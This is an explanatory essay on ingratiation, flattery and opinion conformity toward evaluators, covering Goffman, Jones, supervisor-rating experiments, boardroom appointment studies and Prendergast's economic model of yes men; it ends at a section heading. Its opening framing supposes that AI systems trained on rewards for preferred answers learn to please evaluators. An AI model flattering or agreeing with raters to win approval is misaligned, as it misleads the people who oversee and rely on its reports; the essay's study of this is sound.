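# Ingratiation and impression management toward evaluators: what being judged by approval does to people, and to AI systems trained on it

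## What ingratiation toward an evaluator is

Ingratiation is the attempt to be liked by someone who controls something one wants, mainly through flattery and agreement. Social psychologists began to study it in the early 1960s, and organizational researchers and economists followed, since so much of working life depends on a superior's opinion. Suppose an engineer has to report on a project that her director chose and still believes in, a month before the director rates her work for the year. Two trials went well, and a third went badly enough that she privately thinks the project should stop. She describes the two good trials first, calls the third "a point to watch", and remarks that the director's decision to start early has paid off.

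Every statement in the report may be true, but the director will probably finish it liking the engineer more and understanding the project less well than if he had seen only the trial results. He is the evaluator, the person whose judgement decides a rating, reward, promotion or selection. The engineer has flattered him. She has also shown opinion conformity, which means expressing more agreement with the evaluator than one feels. By softening the news of the third trial, she has engaged in upward filtering, which means withholding, delaying or softening unwelcome information on its way to a superior.

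Real managers describe much the same thing. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, interviewed 23 top managers and directors at American public companies before surveying a larger sample. One manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. The manager said industry conditions had improved at the same time and might have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that".

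### From impression management to ingratiation

Ingratiation is a form of impression management, which is any attempt to control how others see oneself. The classic description of impression management is the sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which treats everyday encounters as a kind of theatre. It examines how a person dealing with others in ordinary work situations "guides and controls the impression they form of him". He may want others to think highly of him, or to think that he thinks highly of them. The second wish can lead to flattery. According to Goffman, some people calculate the impression they give deliberately, some calculate it without quite noticing, and some behave as their role or social standing requires.

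Goffman also saw that observers can check the impression a person tries to make. A person gives one impression by what he says and "gives off" another by everything else he does, and observers use the second, which he controls less well, to check the first. Goffman had done fieldwork in a farming community in Shetland, where he watched a crofter's wife serve local dishes to a visitor from the mainland. She listened to his compliments with a polite smile while noting how fast he brought the fork to his mouth. Visitors can learn to control that too, but Goffman thought the observer usually keeps the advantage, because people are better at spotting faked spontaneity than at faking it. Some people are better at faking it than others, and organizational researchers use the term political skill for the ability to read others at work and influence them while appearing sincere.

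Goffman (1956) observed that performers hide or play down whatever does not fit the ideal picture of themselves and their product. He mentioned officials who liked to correct the flaws in their reports before a stenographer, let alone a superior, saw them. He also noted that if customers judge a service on both speed and quality, quality will tend to suffer, because the performer can hide poor work but not slowness. Concern for an evaluator's opinion can therefore change the work itself as well as how the performer presents it, especially in the aspects the evaluator is least able to see.

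Goffman wrote about nearly all of social life. The American social psychologist Edward E. Jones wrote about a narrower subject in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, where he defined the behaviour as strategic acts "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about how attractive one's personal qualities are. The phrase "particular other person" connects the idea to evaluators, since people don't ingratiate themselves with the public at large. Jones called the acts illicit because people tacitly understand that praise and agreement are offered for their own sake, and the ingratiator uses them to get something else. The social psychologist Roos Vonk, summarizing Jones in an encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*, gives as typical aims a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade.

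Whether an act is ingratiation therefore depends on its motive. In Vonk's example, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if one hopes to borrow the friend's car, and kindness if not. This makes ingratiation hard to measure, because observers can see a compliment but have to guess the motive. Experimenters can control the motive by instructing some participants to make another person like them, then recording what they do. They can also expose participants to an actor who ingratiates, and compare their reactions with those of people who met a neutral actor or only watched the actor flatter someone else. Field researchers cannot control motives, so they have to ask employees what they do or supervisors what they have noticed, and both groups have a stake in the answers.

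Researchers also disagree somewhat over whether sincere praise can count as ingratiation. Park and colleagues note that some theorists think an ingratiator's compliments can be honest opinions, but they themselves studied compliments in which managers overstated what they thought. Vonk adds that ingratiators are often unaware of what they are doing, so a definition that required a conscious plan would leave out many important cases.

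Jones thought that ingratiation works mostly by selective truth and only occasionally by outright lies. A false statement about the project could later embarrass the engineer, whereas a true statement about the good trials, placed first, has nearly the same effect and carries little risk. Later research on deception calls this technique paltering, which *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, defines as the active use of truthful statements to leave a misleading impression, as distinct from lying or keeping quiet. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to stating a falsehood. Negotiators have less reason than subordinates to be liked, but their preference is what Jones's account would lead us to expect. Lying about an opinion is less risky, because nobody can easily show that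 a manager admires a strategy less than he claims. Exaggerated admiration is common in the flattery that chief executives receive, according to earlier research that Park and colleagues cite.

### Being liked and being thought competent

Jones returned to the subject in 1982 with Thane Pittman, and together they sorted self-presentation by the impression that a person is after. Lewis and Neighbors (2005) are among the many researchers who have since used their list of five strategies:

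- Self-promotion, in which people draw attention to their accomplishments in order to seem capable.
- Ingratiation, which aims at seeming likeable.
- Exemplification, in which people stay late or take on thankless work in order to seem dedicated and morally worthy.
- Intimidation, which aims at seeming dangerous to cross.
- Supplication, in which people display weakness in order to seem in need of help.

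All five can be aimed at an evaluator, and a single employee may use several in a week. Greenwald and Breckler (1985) point out in *To Whom Is the Self Presented?* that Goffman, like Jones and Pittman, had an outer audience in mind, meaning other people whose impressions one wants to shape. As their title hints, a person may also be performing for himself.

Of the five, self-promotion is the one researchers most often conflate with ingratiation. But an ingratiator wants the evaluator's affection, while a self-promoter wants the evaluator's respect. Jones and his colleagues found in the 1980s that flattery and opinion conformity tended to produce liking and that self-promotion did not, and concluded that "self-promotion is not ingratiating". Park and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis, which pooled 69 studies, found a similar result. The two also give the evaluator different information.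 An employee who boasts makes a claim about her own work, which the evaluator can in principle check against the work. An employee who praises the evaluator's judgement says nothing about her own work, and the evaluator is poorly placed to check the praise. A study that combines boasting and flattery into one score may report a weak effect for both when one has a stronger effect and the other has none.

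Vonk counts doing favours among the tactics of ingratiation. People do favours in order to be liked, and a favour, like a compliment, makes the recipient feel he owes something back. Others treat it as a separate construct. Park and colleagues left it out of their study, partly because researchers agree less about it than about flattery and opinion conformity, and partly because they saw no clear reason why a favour would make a chief executive overrate his own strategic judgement. The second reason seems better to me. A favour may win an undeserved rating, but it gives the evaluator something useful and does not give him a false belief about himself or his project. When the favour is extra work, the rating may be deserved. The narrower usage, in which ingratiation means mainly flattery and opinion conformity, keeps these cases separate.

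### How supervisors rate, and how far they agree

Ingratiation matters most where an opinion decides the outcome. Subjective evaluation means judging work by an evaluator's opinion because no objective measure of it is available. A company can count a salesman's sales, but it has no similar count for an engineer, so it asks her director. Typically he fills in a form once a year, scoring several aspects of her job and her work overall, say from 1 to 5. Employers use these scores to judge individuals and to help them improve. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* explains that researchers use them as the measure of job performance when they test whether, for instance, a hiring exam picks good workers.

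One way to test supervisors' ratings of job performance is to have two supervisors who know the same employees score them separately, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from -1 (a perfect linear relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together). The correlation between the two supervisors' scores is called the interrater reliability of the ratings. The most widely used estimate comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), a meta-analysis that put it at 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Other estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.60, and researchers have recently reopened the question.

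A reliability of 0.52 is moderate agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, an employee whom one supervisor places in the top half will land in the other's top half about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. In the standard model of measurement, roughly half of the variation in one supervisor's scores reflects something a colleague would also see. The rest is specific to that supervisor or to the day he filled in the form. The same meta-analysis found that supervisors agree with themselves more than with each other, so carelessness is not the whole explanation. Each has a fairly steady view of an employee that the other does not share. Flattery could produce this gap if the engineer flatters only one of them, but so could the two supervisors seeing different parts of her work, so low agreement does not prove that ingratiation took place.

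Unreliable ratings also weaken the correlation between ratings and anything else. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the observed correlation, r, by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which gives a corrected correlation, rho. Suppose a study finds r = 0.20 between how much employees flatter their supervisors and how highly those supervisors rate them. With a reliability of 0.52, rho is 0.20 / √0.52, or about 0.28. At r = 0.20, employees who flatter more than average get an above-average rating about 56 times in 100, and at rho = 0.28, about 59 times. If the measure of flattery is also unreliable, the correction divides by the square root of its reliability too, and rho rises further.

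So rho is always the larger figure, and anyone comparing two studies has to know which figure each one reports. Correcting by interrater reliability also treats whatever two supervisors do not share as noise, including one supervisor's private fondness for an employee who flatters him. Rho therefore estimates how ingratiation relates to performance as any supervisor would see it, and r is the better starting point for learning how flattery affects the rating that the flattered supervisor actually gives.

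### Selection by approval

Ratings affect pay, promotion and dismissal, which in turn affect how people behave. Approval-based selection is any process that keeps, promotes or reinforces behaviour because an evaluator approved of it. It can work on one person, who notices that agreeable reports are well received and writes more of them. It can also work on a whole organization without anyone changing, if agreeable people are promoted and blunt ones leave. Neither route requires anyone to intend flattery. Both depend on a gap between what the evaluator approves of and what would serve him if he knew everything. Where there is no gap, selection by approval rewards good work.

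Researchers explain what happens in that gap in five ways. The view closest to Jones's is that flattery and agreement work by making the evaluator like the person who offers them. Economists have argued that agreeing with the boss is a rational response to subjective evaluation, since a worker whose pay depends on the boss's opinion gains by matching it. Other researchers think people withhold bad news mainly because they fear the consequences and mistrust their superior, and that they think little about winning affection. Sceptics think evaluators are seldom fooled and discount praise from people who need something from them. The most general view is that any learner selected by approval will learn to please, including an AI system trained with rewards for the answers people prefer.

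These views differ on four questions. The first is how much ingratiation changes ratings, and whether it also changes the evaluator's own judgement. The second is whether people learn to ingratiate from the rewards it brings, and whether they know they are doing it. The third is which ways of evaluating people make them less likely to flatter or hide bad news. The fourth is whether AI systems trained on human approval behave in the same way, or whether the resemblance is only superficial.

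## The view that flattery and agreement work by making the evaluator like you

Jones's explanation is the simplest of the five. The engineer praises the director and agrees with him, so he comes to like her and rates her more favourably on the form. The same thing happens outside work, as when people warm to neighbours who admire their gardens. The flatterer needs little cunning, and the evaluator need not be very foolish. He may still believe that he judges everyone by their work.

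### From a compliment to a reward

The management researchers Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, draw the argument from Jones and later social psychology. When the engineer remarks that the early start has paid off, the director learns that she admires his judgement. Jones wrote that "people find it hard not to like those who think highly of them", a tendency psychologists call reciprocal attraction. That liking can then affect how the director rates her. With no objective measure to constrain him, he will probably put a failed trial down to bad luck rather than bad planning if he likes her. If flattery works through liking, it should affect how likeable people seem more than how competent they seem, and the reviews that Westphal and Stern cite report that pattern.

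Opinion conformity also works because people tend to like those who share their attitudes and values. If the engineer says that she too would have started early, the director sees someone who thinks as he does. Her agreement also compliments him indirectly by implying that his opinion is sound. The similarity need only be apparent. *Effects of supervisor-subordinate similarity on performance evaluations* distinguishes three kinds of similarity: how similar supervisor and subordinate believe they are, how similar they are demographically, and whether they agree on what earns a high merit raise. Perceived similarity had the strongest relationship with subordinates' job satisfaction and with the ratings of their performance and pay. This fits the idea that agreement works by making people seem alike, although a supervisor may also see himself in people whose work he already admires.

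A compliment, like a favour, also creates an obligation, because people commonly expect one another to return what they receive. Psychologists call this the norm of reciprocity. According to the research that Westphal and Stern review, people often return the compliment by speaking well of the flatterer to a third person, who in a company may sit on the committee that decides promotions.

A director might give the engineer the same inflated rating because he likes her or because he feels he owes her a favor. If he likes her, he believes the rating, but if he is returning a favor, he may know he is being generous and still have an accurate picture of the project. So if flattery works mainly through reciprocity, it distorts what evaluators report more than what they think.

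Jones also thought flattery could work on someone who sees through it. Paraphrasing Emerson, he observed that flattery pleases us because it shows that we are "of importance enough to be courted". On this account, a subordinate's deference is itself a compliment because it confirms the superior's power, and people like those who confirm their power. Sceptics ask how often evaluators see through flattery and whether they then discount it.

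### Experiments with a planted subordinate

In an ordinary office, it is very hard to tell whether flattery and agreement improve evaluations by making the supervisor like the employee. Agreeable employees may also be good at their jobs, and a supervisor who already likes an employee will draw friendlier behaviour from them. An experimenter can rule out both explanations by deciding in advance how the subordinate will behave and how well he will perform.

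Wayne and Ferris tested this view in a 1990 study that later work has built on. Ninety-six undergraduates each dealt with a subordinate who used either a lot of impression management or a little, and whose performance was high, average or low. The students then rated how much they liked the subordinate, how good the work was, and the quality of their relationship, which organizational researchers call exchange quality. Exchange quality matters because supervisors form closer working relationships with some subordinates than with others. Subordinates in closer relationships tend to get more support and guidance, have more say in decisions and leave less often. These relationships also tend to be fairly stable, so an early advantage can last.

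Wayne and Ferris proposed that impression management and actual performance both affect exchange quality by changing the supervisor's liking and ratings of the subordinate. An experiment that varies performance separately from impression management can compare subordinates who do equally good work but differ in whether they ingratiate, which a survey of real offices can't quite do. Wayne and Ferris then ran a field study that measured influence tactics, liking, ratings and exchange quality at work. Bolino, Klotz and Daniels (2014), in *The Impact of Impression Management Over Time*, cite their research as evidence that ingratiation makes supervisors find subordinates more likeable, but cite other studies for the claim that it also raises ratings of the work itself.

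Wayne and Ferris suspected that impression management matters most while a supervisor is still forming an opinion of someone. Meta-analyses were consistent with this, finding stronger effects in job interviews than in performance appraisals. More than twenty years later, Bolino and colleagues tested the idea by asking 86 business students, over half of whom had supervised people before, to each supervise a new "subordinate" who was learning to enter transactions on an accounting spreadsheet. The subordinate was a man working for the experimenters, so they could control how well he performed.

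Each session lasted two hours and had five rounds. The student explained the accounting rules, and the confederate worked on six transactions for two minutes. The student then recorded how much he or she liked the confederate, evaluated the work and discussed it with him. Bolino and colleagues randomly assigned the confederate to ingratiate himself, promote himself, apologize, justify his mistakes or do none of these. They dropped the data of four students who said they had guessed that he was a confederate.

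Supervisors liked the ingratiating confederate more than the neutral one, by about the same margin in all five rounds. Ingratiation also raised his performance ratings, and this effect grew stronger with repetition, although the researchers had predicted that it would fade after an initial rise. His largest gains over the neutral confederate came after the second and fourth rounds. This is good evidence that ingratiation causes liking and can cause higher ratings, because chance, not the supervisor's prior feelings, decided who met the ingratiator.

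The evidence still has limits. The statistics for ingratiation compare only 34 supervisors, and a two-hour session with a stranger is weak evidence about a relationship that has lasted three years. Supervisors had nothing to lose by being generous. The experiment also cannot isolate a mechanism. Bolino and colleagues use the broader sense of ingratiation, which includes favours, so ingratiation may produce reciprocal attraction, a sense of similarity and a feeling of debt all at once.

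The apologizing confederate was liked no better than the neutral one, but his apologies raised his performance ratings for a time. The effect faded as he kept apologizing. An apology may change how the supervisor explains a mistake, for instance by persuading him that it will not happen again. If apologies can improve a rating without increasing liking, some of the effect of ingratiation may not depend on liking either.

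### Following new pairs at work

In offices, where ratings have consequences, researchers have mostly had to measure what people do of their own accord. Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, improved on the usual single survey by following new pairs of supervisors and subordinates. They measured the subordinate's impression management, the supervisor's liking for the subordinate and how similar to the subordinate the supervisor felt six weeks after the pairs began working together, and collected performance ratings after six months.

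They expected impression management to affect ratings through liking and perceived similarity, and they tested this with a path model. A path model breaks an association into links and gives each link a coefficient, which measures how much one quantity changes when the one before it changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subordinates who are one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average in impression management are 0.3 standard deviations above average in how much their supervisors like them. Suppose also that each standard deviation of liking goes with ratings 0.4 standard deviations higher. The indirect effect of impression management through liking is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12 standard deviations, and any path through perceived similarity adds its own product. Because the coefficients multiply, two sizeable links can produce a modest effect, which is one reason to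 expect flattery to change ratings less than it changes liking.

Wayne and Liden found support for the model as a whole and for several of its links, but not all. Impression management had a significant indirect effect on the ratings that supervisors gave at six months, as the liking view predicts. Liking was recorded at six weeks, so the later ratings cannot have caused it.

But the time gap separates only liking from the later rating. Wayne and Liden measured impression management, liking and perceived similarity at the same point, so they could show only that flattery and liking were associated. A supervisor may take to a new employee in the first week for some other reason, and the employee may respond by being pleasant and agreeing with him. The link between liking and the rating may also partly reflect good work, which could lead a supervisor to like a subordinate at six weeks and rate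 him highly at six months. The experiments show that ingratiation can cause liking. Wayne and Liden found the pattern this would produce in real workplaces, but their design cannot show how much of it flattery causes.

According to Bolino and colleagues, a 1997 study by Wayne, Liden, Graf and Ferris again linked ingratiation to greater likeability and self-promotion to less. They also cite 1994 research by Judge and Bretz that associated ingratiation with more career success and self-promotion with less. Westphal and Stern list higher salary increases and faster advancement among the outcomes that earlier studies had linked to ingratiation. If evaluators rewarded whoever supplied the most favourable information, self-promotion should work at least as well as flattery, since it bears directly on the work. It often does worse, which is one of the better arguments that being liked matters. However,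 salary and promotion are distant from any one conversation, and many things about a person affect both how he treats superiors and how far he rises.

### Flattery and seats on the board

Westphal and Stern report the largest effects in this literature, from a setting where the evaluator's recommendation matters a great deal. Large companies have outside directors, who sit on the board without working for the company and are supposed to check its management. Most are senior managers at other large companies. Boards often ask the chief executives among their outside directors to suggest new members, so a manager's chance of getting a seat on another company's board may depend on their own chief executive.

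In January 2000 Westphal and Stern sent questionnaires to 2,477 senior managers at 350 companies chosen at random from the *Forbes* 500, an index of large and mid-sized American firms, and 1,049 managers replied. Thirteen items measured ingratiation toward the chief executive, six on agreement and disagreement, four on praise and reassurance, and three on favours and advice. Managers reported, for example, how far they expressed agreement with the chief executive's view "even when you do not completely share" it, and how often in the past year they had complimented his insight or challenged his strategy. Challenges lowered the ingratiation score.

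Self-reports of flattery may be inaccurate, so Westphal and Stern also asked the chief executives about the same behaviour. For the 416 pairs in which both answered, the overall kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Two supervisors usually agree much less about an employee's work, although compliments should be easier to recall than performance is to judge. Their main results changed little when they used the chief executives' answers to measure ingratiation.

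They then followed appointments for two years among managers who had no outside board seat at the start. Managers who ingratiated themselves more were more likely to join boards on which their chief executive sat. The researchers estimated that a manager's chance of an appointment rises by 64 percent if, over a year, he challenges the chief executive's strategic opinion one time fewer than average, compliments his strategic insight two more times and does him one more personal favour. Stern said in Kellogg Insight's *Ingratiating Behavior Provides Alternative Path to the Boardroom* (2008) that the size of the effect had surprised them.

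About 9 percent of the 1,478 pairings of a manager with a board ended in an appointment, so a 64 percent increase raises the chance only from about 9 in 100 to about 15. The simple correlation between ingratiation and appointment was 0.26, a moderate association that leaves most of the variation in appointments unexplained. It is larger than the 0.15 for holding a degree from an elite undergraduate institution. The 64 percent also combines a compliment, a favour and a withheld objection, so it doesn't measure the effect of praise alone.

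Westphal and Stern tested the rival explanation that ambitious, socially skilled people both flatter their superiors and collect board seats. If that were the whole explanation, ingratiation toward one's chief executive should also predict appointments at boards where he has no connections. Across nearly 350,000 such pairings, it did not. It did predict appointments at boards one step removed, where a fellow chief executive from the same nominating committee served. Of the chief executives who answered a question about this, 89 percent said that names are commonly passed between boards this way. The researchers also asked members of nominating committees whom the chief executives had recommended. Once they controlled for the recommendation, the association between ingratiation and appointment shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Flattery therefore seems to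 work by securing the chief executive's recommendation.

These checks do not rule out the possibility that chief executives recommended some managers on merit. A chief executive knows things about his managers that unconnected boards do not, and he may recommend one because he thinks the manager has excellent judgement, perhaps because the two of them reach the same conclusions. Such a manager would score high on several of the thirteen items without any ingratiation. He would have little cause to disagree, he might often praise ideas he sincerely thought good, and he might offer unrequested advice outside his own area, which the scale counts as a favour. Westphal and Stern controlled for rank, experience, friendship and how often the two met, but not for the chief executive's opinion of the manager's ability.

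Westphal and Stern's next study, *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)* (2007), surveyed 760 outside directors about their own behaviour and, as Conner (2007) describes in *Butter Your Way to the Top*, that of their fellow directors. According to Emerald Publishing's summary of the study, the directors sat on the boards of 300 companies, and over the next two years 169 of them received a seat at a company where a fellow director was chief executive or served on the nominating committee. The summary also reports that a couple of extra compliments to that colleague, one more favour and one fewer disagreement over strategy raised the chance of such a seat by more than 70 percent. Giving management advice and information seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30 percent.

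Directors who monitored management closely and tried to control its decisions, as shareholders expect them to, were less likely to get another board seat. The performance of the company they served made little or no difference to their chances. Boards filled this way would become more deferential as members were replaced, even if no director changed his behaviour.

### Who gains most from it

The two studies had different results for women and ethnic minorities. In the 2006 data, ingratiation helped them more than it helped white men. It also helped managers more if they lacked an elite undergraduate degree, membership of an exclusive social club or an upper-class background. Women and ethnic minorities were less likely to get a board seat, but this disadvantage was no longer statistically detectable among those who ingratiated themselves much more than average. Westphal and Stern concluded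 that flattery can partly make up for not belonging to the elite or the majority. They also called this a subtle form of discrimination, because some managers had to flatter more to get the same chance.

In the 2007 data, women and ethnic minorities gained less than white men from the same amount of ingratiation or advice, and lost more for the same amount of monitoring. According to Emerald Publishing's summary, 20 of the 131 women and 11 of the 81 directors from ethnic minorities received one of the appointments in question, or about 15 and 14 percent. The figure for all directors surveyed was 22 percent.

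The findings may differ because the candidates were in different positions. The managers in the 2006 study were outsiders seeking a first board seat from their own chief executives, all of whom were white men, and deference may have reassured those executives that an unfamiliar kind of candidate would fit in. The directors in the 2007 study already had seats and were courting their peers, who may have needed less reassurance. But this explanation is after the fact, and the 2007 comparison rests on a few dozen appointments. It is safer to say that the benefit of ingratiation depends on who offers it than to say who benefits more.

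The two surveys are not independent, because the same two researchers designed both. They also wrote a sequel on subtler tactics, *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (Stern and Westphal, 2010), and Westphal contributed to the work of Park and colleagues on flattered chief executives. Conner, Kellogg Insight and Emerald Publishing report the findings without testing them. Other teams' work with students and ordinary supervisors supports the general direction of the results, but the evidence for the size of the effect in boardrooms comes from one line of research with one set of methods. A survey by an unconnected team would do more to establish that size than another from the same team.

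### Liking or a preference for deference

Westphal and Stern's 2006 study did not directly measure how much the chief executive liked the manager or felt indebted to him. They inferred liking from the psychology research they had reviewed, and showed only that a recommendation linked the flattery to the board seat. Westphal's later work offers more direct support. The University of Michigan describes a study in which directors who won appointments were more likely to have built up their own admiration for a high-status colleague just before meeting him. Those colleagues then rated them as highly likeable. Flattery may therefore be best at winning the other person's liking when the flatterer has convinced himself, at least during the meeting, that he means it.

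But Westphal and Stern themselves suggest that a chief executive who recommends an agreeable manager may be choosing someone who won't openly challenge a chief executive's strategy. Directors of large companies disapprove of such challenges, and in earlier research directors who made them were invited to fewer informal meetings and asked for advice less often. The chief executive would be right to expect this restraint, because managers' ingratiation toward their own chief executive correlated at 0.42 with their ingratiation toward another one two years later, when they were outside directors.

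In that case the flattery has given the evaluator accurate information about a quality he wants, and the shareholders whom the new director is supposed to protect lose out. To separate this from the effect of liking, researchers would need to find chief executives who are fond of a manager but expect him to be a difficult director, and see whether they recommend him anyway.

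## The view that agreeing with the boss is a rational response to subjective evaluation

If Jones was right, the engineer's flattery works because the director comes to like people who admire him. Economists can explain the same behaviour even when the director is immune to praise. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Canice Prendergast (1993) argued that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion whenever a firm relies on subjective evaluation. On his account, the incentive comes from the firm's need to get people to work hard, so the engineer would write the same agreeable reports for a director who disliked her.

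### Who knows what

The economist Robin Hanson summarized the set-up in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design feature. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss also has an estimate, but a rougher one. Nobody will ever learn anything more about the right answer.

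Suppose an engineer has to estimate how many more months of testing her product needs. The company will launch the product only once, so nobody will find out whether a different length of time would have been better. The director wants a careful answer but cannot see how much care she takes. A flat salary gives her no reason to be careful, and a bonus for a long report would only encourage her to write a long one.

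The director's own opinion is the one thing he has that is related to the truth. If he and the engineer are both aiming at the right answer, the closer she gets to it, the closer she will tend to be to him. Say his opinion has a variance of 4, meaning that his squared error averages 4 and he is typically about two months off. A careful engineer's estimate has a variance of 1 and a careless one's has a variance of 9. If their errors are unrelated to his, the variances add, so the squared gap between the two estimates averages 5 if she is careful and 13 if she is careless. A bonus that shrinks as the gap grows therefore rewards care. The director need not think he is right, since he uses his opinion as a rough measure only because he has no other.

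Hanson adds that a boss with several employees can also compare each one's estimate with the others', which gives the boss a second benchmark of the same kind.

### How ten months becomes five

The bonus works as intended as long as the engineer knows nothing of the director's opinion. But it gives her a reason to find out what he thinks, and she may be able to learn something about it. Suppose her trials point to 10 months, with a variance of 1. From a remark he made in a meeting, she gathers that he has about 4 months in mind. She may have misread him, so her reading also has a variance of 1 around his actual opinion. Before the trials and the remark, she had no idea of the answer (a flat prior, in statistical terms).

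Her honest estimate should use both pieces of evidence, because the director knows something too. The standard method is to weight each piece by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Her trials have a precision of 1. As evidence about the right answer, the remark contains the director's error (variance 4) and her own misreading (variance 1), so its variance is 5 and its precision 0.2. The honest estimate is therefore

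(10 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 10.8 / 1.2 = 9 months.

Her bonus depends on a different quantity, the director's opinion. The remark is good evidence about that, with a variance of 1 and a precision of 1. Her trials are weaker evidence about it. They tell her roughly where the truth lies, and his opinion should be somewhere near the truth, but her error and his both come in between, so the variance is 5 and the precision 0.2. Her best guess at his opinion is

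(10 × 0.2 + 4 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) = 6 / 1.2 = 5 months.

If the director deducts from her bonus in proportion to the squared gap, she does best on average by reporting 5. She uses the same two numbers in both calculations, with the weights swapped.

Part of her move away from 10 months is reasonable. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a person cannot simply ignore the information in a superior's instruction, even when her own evidence contradicts it. Here that information accounts for one month of the change, from 10 to 9. The other four months are opinion conformity. A colleague who saw only the trial results and the final report could not tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from conformity.

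### What the director loses

A director who understands all this might try to recover the engineer's trial result from her report. He knows that the report is one sixth trials and five sixths remark, so he can multiply it by six and subtract five times his own opinion. But he does not know exactly what she took from his remark. Suppose her trials pointed to 10 months and she reports 5. If his real opinion is 3 months, he calculates 30 − 15 and concludes that her trials pointed to 15. If his real opinion is 5, he calculates 30 − 25 and concludes that they pointed to 5. Each month by which she misread him becomes five months of error in his estimate, which has a variance of 26 instead of 1.

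He can still combine this poor reconstruction with his own opinion, again weighting each by its precision. The table gives the variance of the resulting estimate for engineers who differ in care and honesty but hear the same remark.

| What the director has to go on | Variance of his final estimate |
|---|---|
| His own opinion only | 4.0 |
| A careful engineer's honest estimate | 0.8 |
| A careless engineer's honest estimate | 3.0 |
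| A careful engineer's report, shaded to match him | 3.5 |

The director learns more from a careless engineer who is honest than from a careful one who is trying to match him. Prendergast identified this trade-off between effort and honesty. A firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts, because an employee who gains nothing by agreeing has no reason to slant her report. The firm then gets less effort, but in some cases that is the smaller loss.

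Prendergast also found that the incentive to conform causes inefficiency even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. Economists had usually explained weak incentives by saying that workers dislike risking their income, and in the simplest textbook models a firm can motivate a risk-neutral worker without any loss of efficiency.

He also expected the desire to conform to make decision-making more centralized. The table shows one possible reason. Consulting an honest, careful engineer cuts the variance of a director's estimate by about four fifths, but consulting one who echoes him cuts it by only about an eighth. A director whose engineers echo him may reasonably stop asking them and decide everything himself, though this can look arrogant.

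### Why a bigger bonus does not fix it

Suppose the director deducts $100 from the engineer's bonus for each unit of squared gap. Before she hears the remark, running careful trials cuts the expected squared gap from 13 to 5, which earns her $800. After the remark, she can already guess his opinion fairly well, so careful trials cut the expected squared gap only from about 0.93 to 0.83, which earns her about $10. If she wouldn't run careful trials for less than $400, she will run them in the first case and skip them in the second.

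The director would have to make the deduction 84 times as steep to restore the original incentive. But that would also make knowing his opinion more valuable to her. Hearing the remark is worth about $420 to a careful engineer when the deduction is $100 a unit, and about $35,000 at 84 times that rate, so she would have good reason to spend much of the year learning what he thinks.

In this simple version any bonus, however small, moves the report from 9 to 5, since the engineer loses nothing by changing it. Most people dislike misleading others at least a little. Suppose the engineer feels $100 worth of discomfort for each unit of squared distance between her report and her honest estimate. She then reports a weighted average of 9 and 5. With no bonus scheme she reports 9, with a deduction of $100 she reports 7, and with a deduction of $300 she reports 6. Each increase in the incentive therefore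 makes the report less honest, even when the employee has scruples.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, deny that firms have to make this choice. They show that under well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully, and the firm does as well as if it could observe everything. In the engineer's case, the director might ask her what she thinks he believes and what her trials showed, and let her bonus depend only on the first answer. She would answer 5 to the first question and 10 to the second. She has no reason to lie about her trials because that answer doesn't affect her bonus.

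This answers Prendergast's claim in theory, but the engineer's director would have trouble using it. Her bonus would still need the very steep deduction to make her careful, so an unlucky guess could cost her more than a year's salary. Her second answer must also have no effect on anything she cares about. If she suspects that the director remembers the 10 when he decides on promotions, she again has a reason to agree with him.

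Competition for promotion may itself produce yes men. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins studied a contest in which employees gather private information, make an investment decision and win prizes by rank. They found that competition can make employees' decisions agree too much with preconceived ideas, sometimes so much that the firm does best with no contest.

### Why bosses don't keep quiet

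Hanson thinks Prendergast's model leaves out something important about real yes men, because their bosses usually make their opinions plain. A boss in the model should hide his opinion until the last possible moment, since an employee who knows it has no reason to investigate. He should also try to stop employees from comparing notes. For example, if the director hid his opinion well enough that the engineer's reading of it had a variance of 20 instead of 1, she would report about 8.8 months, compared with an honest estimate of 9.8.

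Hanson offers two explanations for why a boss might want his subordinates to agree with him. He may want to show dominance and prove that he has their full cooperation. Or he may have a boss of his own, who judges him by the same method and compares his opinion with those of his staff. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with him looks foolish to his own boss, so he has a reason to let them know what to say. But he also has a reason to seem open to dissent, because he would look incompetent if he demanded agreement too obviously. The higher boss may not want to expose the pretence, because he may have appointed the manager.

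The dominance explanation fits poorly with the rest of the theory, which otherwise does without an evaluator who wants deference for its own sake. The explanation from higher bosses fits better, because everyone still calculates their own interests and the theory only needs another level of hierarchy. A simpler explanation may be that bosses' opinions are hard to hide from people who have to act on them. The director started the project early and has put money into it, so the engineer hardly needs a remark in a meeting to work out what he thinks.

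One reader of Overcoming Bias proposed, presumably partly as a joke, that a boss should announce a fake opinion and fire everyone who agrees with it. The engineer's arithmetic shows a problem with this. An honest engineer would also move from 10 months to 9, because she would take the fake opinion as information. The boss would have to judge how far people moved, which he couldn't do without knowing what they had found out for themselves. If he announced a fake opinion every year, though, employees would put less weight on anything he announced, so he would in effect be hiding his opinion.

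### Effort spent on the person who decides

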